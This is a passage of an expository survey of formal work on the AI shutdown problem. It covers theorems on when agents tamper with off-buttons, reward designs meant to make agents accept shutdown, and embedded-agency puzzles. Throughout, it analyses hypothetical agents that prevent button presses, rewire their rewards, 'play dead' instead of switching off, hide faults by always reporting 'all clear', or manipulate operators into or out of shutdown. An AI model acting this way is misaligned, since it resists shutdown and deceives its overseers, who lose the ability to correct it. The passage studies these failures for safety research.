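The proof starts from the second condition, which lets the agent treat each option as a gamble between running and being shut down. These gambles aren't yet comparable, because a history in which the agent tampered with the button and kept running differs from one in which it kept running without tampering. The third and fourth conditions remove this difference, so all three options become gambles on the same two outcomes, with different odds. If the agent prefers running, the sixth condition implies that it prefers the gamble with the best odds of running, which is Prevent. Transitivity links these comparisons, and the first condition ensures they still hold when all three options are available.

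The sixth condition has to be strict, meaning that a higher chance of the better prize is always better, not just never worse. An agent that judged every gamble by its best possible outcome would satisfy the weaker version and the other five conditions. But it would be indifferent between Prevent, Leave and Press in the example, since all three leave some chance of running. Thorstad restates the sixth condition in the weaker form, so the theorem doesn't follow from the conditions as he lists them. His objection doesn't depend on the difference.

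### Which assumption could a useful agent break?

Thornley wants the theorem to guide engineers. An agent that cares whether the button is pressed but reliably leaves it alone must violate at least one of the theorem's conditions. For each condition, he therefore asks whether people could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether the violation would help.

An agent that doesn't think even one step ahead would be of little use. Preferring better odds of a better outcome seems necessary for acting sensibly under uncertainty. Engineers might be able to train an agent that has intransitive preferences or violates the fourth condition, but Thornley doesn't see how either would keep it from tampering. Utility indifference violates the first condition, because the correction changes how much the agent values shutdown to match the value of what else it could get. However, it has the problems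 that Soares and colleagues found.

That leaves the third condition, which looks like the easiest to attack. If the agent's dislike of tampering lowers the value of Prevent by 3, to 6.4, Leave is still worth 7, so the agent leaves the button alone. The same happens if tampering uses time or energy worth 3, although that violates the assumption that the options affect only the chance of a press.

A fixed penalty on Prevent deters the agent only while the difference in value between running and shutdown is small. Prevent raises the probability of running by 0.4, so its benefit is 0.4 times this difference, and a penalty of 3 deters the agent if the difference is less than 7.5. If running is worth 20 instead of 10, Prevent is worth 15.4 after the penalty and Leave is worth 12, so the agent tampers.

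Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident of having trained an aversion to button manipulation that is strong and general enough for all likely circumstances, because developers can't yet predict or explain the behaviour of AI systems well and the concept seems complex. Soares and colleagues make a similar point about penalties for deception. An agent that still has a reason to deceive will look for forms of deception that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. They compare adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element beside the heating coil.

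These are good reasons for caution, but they are not part of the proof. Whether training can produce a sufficiently strong and general aversion is an empirical question.

Another problem is what counts as tampering. The proof represents Prevent and Press only by their effects on the chance that someone presses the button. Suppose a robot notices that one of its sensors has failed and tells its supervisor, who is then more likely to switch it off. Telling the supervisor counts as Press because it raises the chance of a press. Thornley's verbal description would presumably exclude this case, since he says that Press challenges human control and that people have total control under Leave. But no formula in the theorem expresses control, so the proof treats an honest report and a forged one as the same option if they raise the chance of a press equally.

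### Do useful agents care about the button?

The first theorem applies only to an agent that has a preference between running and being shut down. Thornley's second theorem addresses why a useful agent would usually have such a preference. It keeps the first and fifth conditions and adds completeness, which means that for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

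If an agent is indifferent between X and Y, any improvement to X, however small, makes it prefer X. An agent with incomplete preferences can have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, where it has no preference between X and Y and still has none after X improves slightly. For example, someone who can't choose between careers in law and music may still have no preference after learning that the law job pays slightly more.

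Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. It can have a short life or a long one, and in each it discovers between 0 and 5 facts. For two lives of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts, which seems a minimal requirement. Suppose the agent is indifferent between a short life with 4 facts and a long one with 2. It must then prefer a short life with 5 facts to that long life, and that long life to a short one with 3. So each long life can tie with at most one short life. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, and the agent has a definite preference in at least 30 of them.

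The mathematics is simple and hard to dispute, so objections have to target the assumption that the agent's preferences are complete. Thornley is exploring agents that violate completeness because they lack preferences between lives of different lengths. The theorem also doesn't establish how often a real agent would face a choice where its preferences matter and tampering is possible. Thornley says this would happen "often", which is plausible but not proved.

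His third theorem deals with the objection that an agent usually has to give something up to tamper. An agent is minimally patient if, in at least one case, it accepts less now for more later. Suppose it prefers finding 5, 2 and 7 facts on three successive days to finding 6, 2 and 5, and also prefers 6, 2 and 5 to finding 6, then 2, then being shut down. By transitivity, it prefers 5, 2 and 7 to 6, 2 and shutdown, so it will give up a fact on the first day to avoid shutdown on the third. If it instead prefers shutdown on the third day to finding 5 facts, a similar argument shows that it will give something up to be shut down. Thornley concludes that more patient agents will give up more, so patience, which makes an agent useful, also makes it harder to switch off.

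In the proof, however, the trade lets the agent both avoid shutdown and find 7 facts on the third day instead of 5. An agent that cared very little about staying on might make this trade mainly for the extra facts, and refuse to give up a whole fact merely to stay on and find 5. So the minimal form of patience shows that some early sacrifice can be worth making when survival comes with a larger later reward, but not how much the agent would sacrifice for survival alone.

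One version of the abstract of *The Shutdown Problem* says Thornley's theorems "show" that agents which meet a few harmless-looking conditions will often interfere with the shutdown button, either to keep people from pressing it or to get it pressed. The published version says the theorems "suggest" this, which is more accurate. They prove what agents with certain preferences would do, but whether agents will often try to influence the button depends on which preferences useful agents have and which choices they face.

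### When a request to shut down is evidence

Thorstad accepts the first theorem for the sake of argument but objects that it leaves out the case where someone has asked the agent to shut down. A preference that holds without a request may not hold after one. For example, when Thorstad's dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, he would rather eat it than drop it, but he drops it if Thorstad tells him to.

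Thorstad therefore adds an earlier step at which a person may ask the agent to shut down. A request tells the agent that someone thinks continuing would be dangerous, and a sensible agent will take this into account. Suppose it concludes that there is a 27% chance of a catastrophe that it values at −100. The expected value of running then falls from 10 to about −20. With shutdown still worth 4 and the same chances of a press, the options are now worth:

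- Prevent: 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × (−20) = −17.6
- Leave: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−20) = −8
- Press: 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−20) = 1.6

The agent that previously prevented the button press now presses the button itself. All six of Thornley's conditions, including indifference to tampering, can still hold, since the agent avoids Prevent only because of its consequences.

Thorstad adds that an agent might care about the request for its own sake. It could be indifferent to tampering when nobody has objected, yet prefer histories in which it obeys a request to histories in which it defies one. Such an agent violates Thornley's third condition once the histories include requests.

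The calculation is correct, but it doesn't refute the theorem. An agent that prefers to be shut down and presses the button behaves as the second half of the theorem predicts. Thornley's definition counts this as a failure because the agent caused the pressing, though by ordinary standards an agent that turns itself off after someone asks it to has behaved well. Thorstad drops the requirement not to cause shutdown, since he doesn't assume that encouraging shutdown is undesirable when the alternative is a catastrophe. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, go further and propose building agents that want to be shut down. They argue that the danger of such agents manipulating people, which Soares and colleagues raised, is less serious than it appears.

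The strongest reply to Thorstad is that evidence changes an agent's beliefs but not its goals, and people most need a shutdown button when the agent's goals are wrong. A request may convince the agent that people will regard the result as a catastrophe, but this matters to the agent only if it also regards the result as bad. Suppose the agent values that catastrophe, which would slow its work only a little, at 9 instead of 10. Even if the request makes the agent certain that the catastrophe will happen, Prevent is worth 8.5, Leave 6.5 and Press 4.5, so the agent still prevents the button from being pressed.

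Carey had already worked out a case like this in 2017, in response to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In this approach, which Thorstad relies on, an AI system is unsure what people value and learns from their instructions. In Carey's game, the AI can take a risky action, take a safe action worth 1, or later shut down, which is worth 0. The risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to people, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it is worth either 2 or −50. Only the human knows θ.

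In 10% of cases, a programming mistake gives the AI the formula 2 + 52θ for the value of the risky action. The AI then values that action at either 2 or 54, so it prefers it to both alternatives whatever θ is. It learns nothing from an order to shut down, because no value of θ would make the order sensible. Instead, it treats the order as one of the random choices it assumes people occasionally make. In the 5% of cases where the formula is wrong and θ is 1, people lose 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Nothing in the game is worth more than 2, so the average result is a loss whatever instructions people give.

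If the programmers instead force the AI to obey shutdown orders, people can follow a strategy worth 0.9 on average. The loss returns if the AI can reach its goal without passing through the place where they could give the order.

Thorstad anticipates this kind of reply. He says defenders could assume that agents will be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them, but would then have to state and defend that assumption. Carey states one such assumption exactly, and a single wrong sign is not a far-fetched mistake. But the game shows only that such a mistake can make an AI ignore requests. It doesn't show that developers are likely to make one in a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, or to miss it during testing.

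Thorstad is right that Thornley's theorem doesn't establish that advanced AI systems will resist shutdown while causing a catastrophe, which is the claim he mainly attacks. That claim needs a premise about how far the systems' goals will differ from ours, and the premise that perfect alignment is hard to achieve is much weaker. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but won't eat him. But his objection does little to reassure designers of a shutdown button. A shutdown request can persuade an agent by giving it evidence if its goals are good enough to make it care about the warning, but designers also want the button to work on agents whose goals aren't.

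### An impossibility result for a single reward

Nayebi claims a broader result than either Soares and colleagues or Thornley, and presents it as a generalization of the 2015 results. According to his Proposition 1, if an agent maximizes its discounted total reward, no single reward function can satisfy all five of the narrower Soares requirements across a certain class of environments.

The environments are partially observable Markov decision processes. These are MDPs in which the agent can't see the state directly and acts on its beliefs about it. Each one contains three special features:

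- an action OFF, which takes the agent to a state it can never leave, where the reward is 0 forever;
- an action REWIRE, which permanently replaces later rewards with a constant more than twice as high as any ordinary reward;
- catastrophic states, which people consider bad but which give the agent a positive reward.

The proof has a part for each feature. First, OFF is worth 0, so the agent won't choose it if any other action is worth more than 0. Second, REWIRE is worth more than everything else. For example, if the highest ordinary reward is 1, the constant is 2.1 and the discount rate is 0.9, honest work is worth at most 10 and rewiring is worth 21. Third, Nayebi adds a state with a high reward that the agent can reach only through a catastrophe, and concludes that the agent will go through the catastrophe to reach it.

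The first part of the proposition depends on fixing every reward after shutdown at 0, as Nayebi's model does. In the 2015 model, the designers' main task is to choose c, the reward for shutting down after a press, and Soares and colleagues show that trouble follows if c is too low. Nayebi's designers can't reward the agent for being off, but they could still reward it for the act of switching off, since the proposition fixes only the rewards that come afterwards. A reward of 100 for choosing OFF in any state where someone has pressed the button would outweigh a reward of 10 for continuing to work. The proof leaves out this possibility by setting the whole value of OFF to 0. Even without such a reward, the first part is only conditional, because the agent chooses OFF if every alternative has a negative value.

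A payment of 100 would not stop the agent from rewiring, because the constant would then have to exceed 200. This makes the second part strong, but it also depends on when the new reward starts. In the proposition, REWIRE replaces later rewards, but in the proof the new reward starts the moment the agent rewires. If the proposition is taken literally, designers can attach a reward of −100 to the act of rewiring. In the example with a constant of 2.1, rewiring is then worth −100 + 0.9 × 21 = −81.1, and honest work is better as long as its rewards aren't negative. The proof works if rewiring also overwrites the penalty.

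The argument also depends on the agent valuing whatever number it will receive after rewiring. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that instead judges plans by its present utility function, and therefore has a reason to keep that function unchanged. Such an agent would have no reason to replace its reward signal unless doing so served its present goals.

The third part conflicts with the second. The new state gives half the reward of the REWIRE constant. If the agent can rewire from the start, it gets more reward by rewiring than by going through a catastrophe, so the optimal policy doesn't follow the path the proof assumes. The argument works only in an environment where REWIRE is unavailable or comes too late.

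### One reward for every environment, or any reward for one?

Two claims about reward functions are easy to confuse here:

- For every reward function, there is an environment in which it fails.
- There is an environment in which every reward function fails.

The second claim is much stronger, and is the one that would worry an engineer with a particular robot in a particular factory. Nayebi's conclusion about satisfying the requirements "across the class" is the first claim. The third part of his proof shows why the difference matters. It takes a finished reward function, adds a state the designers never considered, and assigns it a high reward. Designers who knew about the state could have given it a low one.

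The second part doesn't support the stronger claim, even though rewiring beats every ordinary reward in each environment that Nayebi considers. The constant is defined as more than twice the highest reward the designers chose, so it rises whenever they raise their rewards. A real machine might have a limit on the number that tampering could produce, say 100. If its designers set their highest reward at 60, the constant would have to exceed 120, so the proposition's impossibility proof would not apply to the machine, though this wouldn't make it safe.

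Using a single number can't be the problem either. Nayebi's own design, which he says satisfies the requirements, adds five weighted terms into one number at each step and has the agent maximize the total. The design instead changes which behaviour earns reward, and the game in which he proves that it works has no action like REWIRE.

Repairing these assumptions would still leave a problem with the definition of shutdown resistance. Neither the proposition nor its proof includes anyone pressing a button. OFF is one of the agent's own actions, and in the proof the agent counts as resisting shutdown whenever it prefers to do something else. But an agent that keeps working when nobody has asked it to stop complies with the fifth Soares requirement, and one that switched itself off for no reason would violate the third. Rewiring does plausibly violate the fifth, since the agent abandons its assigned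 goal. Nayebi says that his three results together also violate the second requirement, which forbids incentives to prevent people from pressing the button. Proving that would require a model that includes a person who might press a button and an action the agent could take to stop them.

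## Definitions under which an agent provably accepts shutdown

The impossibility results apply to agents with particular kinds of preferences, but other researchers have proved that agents of a suitable design accept shutdown. Each proof relies on a formal substitute for "accepts shutdown", and an operator would want to know how badly an agent could behave while still satisfying it.

### The off-switch game

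*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a robot that is unsure how much a person values some action. The robot can take the action at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and being off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 2. If the person knows which value is right and switches the robot off only when the action is bad, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the robot waits. If the robot were certain that the action was good, waiting and acting would be worth the same, and it would have no reason to prefer leaving the switch alone.

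The person may also decide wrongly. If the probability of this is e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot bypasses the person once e exceeds 0.4. A robot that is 95% sure the action is good expects 9 from acting and 9.5 − 10e from waiting, so it stops deferring once e exceeds 0.05. In this example, the robot defers only while it thinks the person is less likely than itself to be wrong.

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), Wängberg and colleagues extended the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error. They proved that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics and criticized the original paper's more specific assumptions as typically unrealistic.

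Benavoli and colleagues object in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that this extension treats an irrational person as someone who always picks the worse option. The objection matters little when there are only two replies, because a person who errs 10% of the time behaves like one who is irrational in this sense 10% of the time. They also prove that people who must choose between options they can't compare will look irrational to the robot, since they may choose differently next time. This result is more worrying, because a robot that thinks people are error-prone has less reason to wait for them.

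The main weakness is that the robot's deference depends on its beliefs about human values. In Carey's game from the previous section, an AI with a sign error in its reward formula treats a shutdown order as a random mistake. This doesn't contradict the theorems about deference, because they assume the AI draws correct conclusions from what people do, which the wrong formula prevents. Carey says a wrong prior or discount rate can cause similar problems.

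The obvious fixes create new problems. As in the 2015 model, a large enough reward for shutting down makes even a correctly programmed AI switch itself off. If programmers instead make an AI indifferent to shutdown and have it defer whenever it is indifferent, it will defer wherever it could affect the chance of shutdown. Carey thinks this defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy. He would prefer a guarantee that depends on one small, verified module working correctly, rather than on a whole model of human values.

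### Shutdown instructability

*Human Control*, Carey's later paper with Everitt, describes shutdown with a causal model. The AI makes a decision that may influence a person, the person decides whether to request shutdown, and the AI then decides how to respond. The AI is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience.** If a request occurs, the AI and any subagents shut down with probability 1. In symbols, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where H = 0 is a request and S = 0 is shutdown. The "do" means that the model imposes the request from outside, whatever the person would otherwise have done.
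- **Vigilance.** The AI ensures that the person requests shutdown whenever, given what the person can observe, continuing has a lower expected value than shutting down.
- **Caution.** Shutting down has an expected value of at least 0 for the person.

Obedience covers shutdown requests that are never made, so the causal model defines what an agent would have done if asked. A robot that locks its supervisor out of the control room may be obedient, but it fails vigilance if the supervisor needs to stop it and can't. Caution excludes an AI that makes itself indispensable, for example by arranging for a hospital's ventilators to fail when it is switched off. The other conditions might not exclude this AI, because a vigilant person might never have reason to stop it.

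Such an AI provably benefits people. Whenever continuing would be worse than shutting down, vigilance ensures a shutdown request and obedience ensures that the AI complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. The overall result is therefore at least as good as always shutting down, which by caution is worth at least 0.

Carey and Everitt also compare their definition with one based only on results. They describe a "shutdown aligned" chatbot that manipulates its users and then does the opposite of what they request, but works out what they really want and shuts down exactly when it should. This chatbot serves its users well except when they simply want it to obey.

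Carey and Everitt use Turner's idea of non-obstruction. An AI is non-obstructive if people whose values changed would still do at least as well as they would if it were shut down. Carey and Everitt prove that an AI is non-obstructive for every change of values that leaves people vigilant if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. This agreement is weaker evidence of adequacy than the agreement between definitions of computability, because vigilance also determines which changes of values the theorem covers.

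An operator might still object to some agents that meet all three conditions. A person who always requests shutdown counts as vigilant, so an AI that frightens its operators into switching it off every morning can qualify, provided that being off does no harm. Such an AI violates Soares and colleagues' requirement that an agent shouldn't cause its own shutdown. Carey and Everitt mention that their definition also allows other forms of manipulation. For example, an AI could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

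They also claim that a cautious AI that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown through threats, deception or withholding information. This claim is too strong. Suppose shutdown is worth 0, and a run is worth 10 without a fault and −50 with one. Faults occur in 10% of runs, and the AI detects every one but always reports "all clear". Given that message, continuing has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so a person who lets the AI continue is vigilant. If the AI also obeys shutdown requests, it meets the definition. Had it reported its faults, people would have stopped the faulty runs, raising the average value to 9.

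Vigilance and caution are both defined in terms of what people truly value. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that this is a difficulty, because designers who had a utility function for those values could just build an AI to maximize it, and corrigibility was supposed to protect people when the AI's utility function is wrong. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan or favouring actions with small or reversible effects. Their definition specifies precisely what these methods should achieve, though Carey and Everitt expect some of them to fall short.

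Carey and Everitt also analyse causal indifference, a 2016 proposal by Jessica Taylor that repairs two failures of utility indifference. The agent scores each option by adding how well it would do if nobody requested shutdown to how well it would do if somebody did, ignoring its own influence on which happens. In the heavy-machinery example, leaving out the halting code now scores 10 − 1,000, while including it scores 9.99 + 0 (if a proper halt is worth 0), so the agent includes it. The agent also gains nothing by building an arm that presses the button after tails, since imposing "no request" doesn't change how the coin landed. But it has no incentive to keep people properly informed. To prove that the agent is shutdown instructable, Carey and Everitt have to assume that indifference leads to vigilance and caution.

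### Shutting down eventually

A simpler definition needs no model of human values. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) starts with a chosen set of safe states, such as being off, that an agent can't leave. A policy is safe under this definition if it reaches one of those states from any starting state in finite time with probability 1.

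"Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents" studies whether an AI that is safe in testing stays safe in a slightly different setting. Suppose that in one MDP, every policy within ε of optimal takes at most N steps on average to reach a safe state. The paper proves that in any sufficiently similar MDP, every policy within ε/2 of optimal takes at most N + 1 steps on average. Two MDPs are similar if their states offer similar rewards and lead to similar places. Another theorem covers a fixed policy, such as a language model choosing its next token, and limits how fast its probability of shutting down can fall as its inputs change.

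Gunter and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their definition. Unlike a shutdown-instructable agent, an agent that meets it doesn't have to obey shutdown requests or ensure that people make them. It can resist for a while, or improperly influence the decision to shut it down, as long as it shuts down later. They also point out that a small chance of shutdown at every step is enough to meet the definition. A robot that acts once a second, with a one-in-a-million chance of switching off each time, would run for about eleven and a half days on average and could resist its operators the whole time.

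The theorem also requires the safe states to be isolated, meaning that no other state closely resembles them. Gunter and colleagues show why with an agent that "plays dead". They add a state that behaves like shutdown except that the agent has a tiny chance of leaving it at each step, and they redirect every route to shutdown there. This change to the MDP can be arbitrarily small, yet no near-optimal policy ever reaches real shutdown. The isolation condition excludes this case by assumption, but an operator who can't tell a hibernating machine from one that is off would struggle to check that the assumption holds.

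### Ranked rewards

Nayebi adds messages from the AI to the off-switch game and replaces a single reward with five components. From the highest weight to the lowest, they are:

1. **Deference:** +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. **Switch access:** a penalty for changing the probability that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness:** +1 if everything the AI says is true, −1 otherwise.
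4. **Caution:** a penalty for changing a chosen list of other measures, such as the state of the power supply.
5. **Task:** the value of the outcome, between −B and B.

The weights must be far enough apart that lower components can't outweigh higher ones. Suppose B is 1, the caution penalty is either 0 or 1, and the weights are 8, 6, 4, 3 and 1. An AI that waits and leaves the switch alone scores at least 8 − 4 − 3 − 1 = 0, even if it lies, causes side effects and fails at its task. An AI that acts without approval scores at most −8 + 4 + 1 = −3. Nayebi concludes from similar comparisons that the optimal AI always waits, tells the truth and avoids side effects, and only then pursues its task. Benavoli and colleagues go further and give shutdown instructions infinite priority over the task.

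Nayebi's definition of a working switch has a flaw like the one in the invented `Harmful` example. He defines the "agent-off" states as all the states that result when the AI switches itself off, or when it waits and the person replies OFF. The switch counts as working if waiting and receiving OFF leads to one of those states, which is always true because the definition includes every state that follows an OFF reply. If the wires are cut and the AI keeps running after an OFF reply, its running state still counts as "agent-off". Every switch therefore counts as working, and the second component is always 0.

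Designers could fix this by listing the states in which the AI is really off. Even then, the penalty applies to any change in the switch's reliability, so the AI would lose reward for repairing a broken switch. Soares and colleagues want the AI to make such repairs. Penalizing only decreases in reliability would solve that problem.

"Deference" also has an unusual meaning here, since the AI earns the reward by asking permission for every action, whether or not anyone has tried to stop it. This is safer than acting freely, but it is the loss of autonomy that Carey wanted to avoid. A truthful AI can also leave out crucial information, as Nayebi notes, and he relies on the caution component to limit the damage. Among the messages that remain, the AI picks the one that best serves its task, given how the person will respond. If the task reward counts only deliveries, the AI may truthfully report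 that a route is the shortest without mentioning that it crosses a playground.

#### What the error bounds allow

A real AI would learn these components imperfectly. For a single round, Nayebi proves that the probability of a safety failure is at most C(e₁ + 4e₂). Here e₁ is how far the policy falls short of optimal, e₂ is the largest error in the learned reward, and C depends on the gaps between the weights. With the weights above, C is 5/3, so if both errors are 0.01, the probability is at most about 8%.

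His abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem requires a limit on the error in every possible history. Ordinary testing can estimate an average but can't establish such a limit.

The bounds for several rounds are much weaker. The AI might break a rule now to gain reward later, so the theorem requires the safety margins to exceed a bound on all later rewards. The margin for caution is always smaller than the weight on caution, while the bound on later rewards grows with the sum of all the weights, which is more than 4.5 times the weight on caution. The inequality can therefore hold only if the discount factor γ is below 0.1, although Nayebi says suitable weights exist for factors up to 1/3 in the most favourable case. A γ below 0.1 means the AI values a reward two steps ahead at less than a hundredth of an immediate one.

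For larger discount factors, Nayebi suggests capping the rewards, but a cap on every reward would shrink the safety margins too. The bound on failures also contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term for each round. When γ is below 0.1, this factor is over a billion after ten rounds, so the guarantee is uninformative unless the errors are tiny.

The guarantee of benefit over several rounds is weaker still. It requires the worst-case expected task value g to be at least B, the maximum task value. Since g can't exceed B, the two must be equal, and Nayebi's formula then gives a permitted error of 0.

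#### Corrigible but harmful

Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and net benefit are logically independent, using two examples. In one, the action is worth −2 and being off is worth −1. The AI waits, tells the truth and would accept a refusal, but its overseer approves everything, so the result is always −2. In the other, the AI disables the switch and immediately does something slightly beneficial, which violates corrigibility but leaves people better off.

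This fits the ordinary idea of corrigibility well, since a machine can respond perfectly to a careless operator and still do harm. Carey and Everitt can prove that an agent meeting their definition is beneficial because the definition also requires a vigilant person and a harmless shutdown. Nayebi proves the same for the single-round game when he adds those assumptions.

### Preferences between runs of the same length

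Thorstad describes a different approach, which Cullen, Thornley and colleagues (2026) developed from Thornley's earlier work. They try to train agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). Such an agent may prefer one run to another if both last equally long, but has no preference between a shorter run and a longer one. It therefore has the preferential gaps that Thornley proposed as a way around his theorems.

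They measure success with two scores. Let P(l) be the probability that a run lasts l steps. Neutrality is −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l), which is highest when every available length is equally likely. Usefulness compares the agent with the best possible agent at each length:

Usefulness = Σ P(l) × (average coins collected in runs of length l) / (highest possible average for length l).

Suppose that a short run offers 1 coin and a long run 100, and the agent can choose the length.

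| Policy | Neutrality | Usefulness | Average coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always short, collecting everything | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always long, collecting everything | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| Each length half the time, collecting everything | 1 | 1 | 50.5 |
| Always long, missing 10 coins | 0 | 0.9 | 90 |

Three policies have the same Usefulness, although one collects a hundred times as much as another. The policy with the lowest Usefulness collects far more than the one that randomizes.

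Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds, where the agents could collect coins and press a button that extended the run. The training reward, DReST, encouraged the agents to vary the length of their runs, and they reached near-optimal Usefulness and Neutrality. According to Thorstad, the researchers recognize that Usefulness differs from the ordinary notion of usefulness, and they think the expected number of coins captures the ordinary notion better.

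Thorstad regards the lost coins as a high "safety tax". A longer run often lets an agent do more good, but a neutral agent ignores this benefit, however large. In the example, it gives up about half the coins. If ten lengths were available and only the longest were lucrative, it would give up about nine-tenths.

But the difference between the Usefulness score and the ordinary meaning of "useful" also contributes to safety. Suppose that someone will end the run early with probability 0.5, and the agent can spend one coin to reduce this to 0.1. Spending the coin leaves the agent with 0 coins instead of 1 in a short run, or 99 instead of 100 in a long one. Its average rises from 50.5 to 89.1, but its Usefulness falls from 1 to 0.891. A reward based on total coins would therefore encourage the agent to interfere with its own shutdown, while one based on Usefulness would discourage it.

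POST alone doesn't settle this choice, since both options are gambles over runs of different lengths. Designers would also need the agent to reject an option that leaves it worse off at every length. That principle seems reasonable, but it stops the agent from interfering with the button only when the agent would have to give up something it values to do so. If the agent can extend its run without giving anything up, the highest Neutrality score goes to an agent that does so half the time, which an operator who had just asked it to stop probably wouldn't consider accepting shutdown.

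### What each definition leaves out

Soares and colleagues asked for an agent that assists with shutdown, doesn't manipulate or deceive, repairs its safety measures and keeps its successors under control, while otherwise doing its job.

| Definition | Informal requirements it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Waiting in the off-switch game | Accepting shutdown when the agent's model of human values is wrong; honesty; repair; successors |
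| Shutdown instructability | Not provoking shutdown; some deception and manipulation; doing the assigned job |
| Reaching a safe state eventually | Obeying a request promptly; honesty; repair; successors, unless the list of safe states covers them |
| Ranked rewards | Repairing the switch; not misleading people with selected truths; successors (outside the single-round game, and given the same rewards by assumption in the longer one) |
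| Same-length preferences | Obeying a request; honesty; repair; successors |

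## Counterfactuals and logical uncertainty in embedded agency

The theorems about power and shutdown start from models that list an agent's options and specify what follows from each. A real machine is part of the world it acts on, so its next action is a fact about that world, and nobody gives it a table of what would happen if that fact were different. Research on embedded agency tries to define choice and belief for such a machine.

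### What changes when the agent is part of its world

In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant use two characters to explain the difficulty. Alexei is playing a video game, which turns his button presses into images on a screen. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same kind of parts, has no fixed channels for input and output, and can reason about and modify herself.

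AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner, is the formal counterpart of Alexei. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count for more. It discards the programs that don't fit what it has seen, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward under the remaining weights. All these programs are computable but AIXI is not, so none of the worlds it considers could contain AIXI.

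Several ordinary concepts have no agreed definition for Emmy, an embedded agent. Decision theory usually defines the best choice as the action a that maximizes some function f(a), but Emmy takes only one action, and it is unclear what f(a) means for the actions she doesn't take. Bayesian learning usually starts from a list of hypotheses that includes the truth, but no complete description of the world fits inside Emmy's head. If she builds a smarter successor, we need a definition of what it means for the successor to respect her goals, a problem in which Demski and Garrabrant include corrigibility. Parts of Emmy may also pursue goals of their own.

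### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. In the formal version, the agent A and the world U are short programs that can refer to each other's source code. U pays whatever A takes. A searches for proofs of sentences of the form

(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y),

where x and y are 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. If it finds none in the time available, it takes the ten.

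The design looks safe, because taking the ten really does pay more. But if the agent searches for long enough, it takes the five.

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, applies to formal systems that include arithmetic. If such a system proves □P → P, where □P means "the system proves P", then it also proves P. A sound system therefore proves "if P is provable, then P is true" only for sentences P that it already proves, even though the implication is true for every P.

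The proof uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "□S → P". Logicians can construct such a sentence with the method Gödel used for his incompleteness theorems.

1. Suppose the system proves S. Then it also proves □S → P, which is equivalent to S.
2. It proves □S as well, since checking a proof is a routine calculation. Together these give a proof of P, so □P holds.
3. By assumption, □P → P, so P holds.
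4. The system can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself, so it proves □S → P, and therefore S.
5. Having proved S, it also proves □S. Combined with □S → P, this proves P.

In the five-and-ten problem, let P be the sentence "(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)".

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. The agent eventually finds a proof in which x is greater than y, so it takes the five.
3. U then pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
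4. A = 10 is false. An implication with a false first part is true, so the second half of P is also true.
5. P is therefore true. This argument uses only the two programs' source code, so the system can prove □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

(A real search stops after some time, so a fully strict argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.)

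Every step is valid and P is true of this agent, but the designer misused the arrow. In logic, "A = 10 → U = 0" excludes only the case where the agent takes the ten and gets something other than 0. It is therefore true of any agent that takes the five, and so are "A = 10 → U = 10" and "A = 10 → U = 1,000,000".

The designer wanted the formula to express what *would* happen if the agent took the ten. The formula's arrow, which logicians call material implication, doesn't express that, because an implication is true whenever its assumption is false. The same feature of logic let Pechersky prove 3 = 4 from 1 = 2, but here the assumption is false because the agent acted on the proof. The agent can't correct the error from experience either, since it never takes the ten and so never sees the payoff.

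### Repairs that don't quite work

One could change the search so that the agent takes the better action as soon as it has a proof about both payoffs. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the ten here, because the true payoffs are easy to prove. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that misleading proofs can be short too. If someone replaces U with an equivalent program that is harder to analyse, the shortest proof may be a misleading one.

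Another idea is to replace the arrow with conditional probability, so that the agent compares its expected payoff given each action. The probability of getting 10 given that it takes the ten is

P(U = 10 and A = 10) / P(A = 10).

If the agent knows that it will take the five-dollar bill, the expected payoff conditional on taking the ten is 0/0. Lean defines division by zero as zero, so an expected payoff defined as this ratio would be 0 for the ten, and the agent would take the five.

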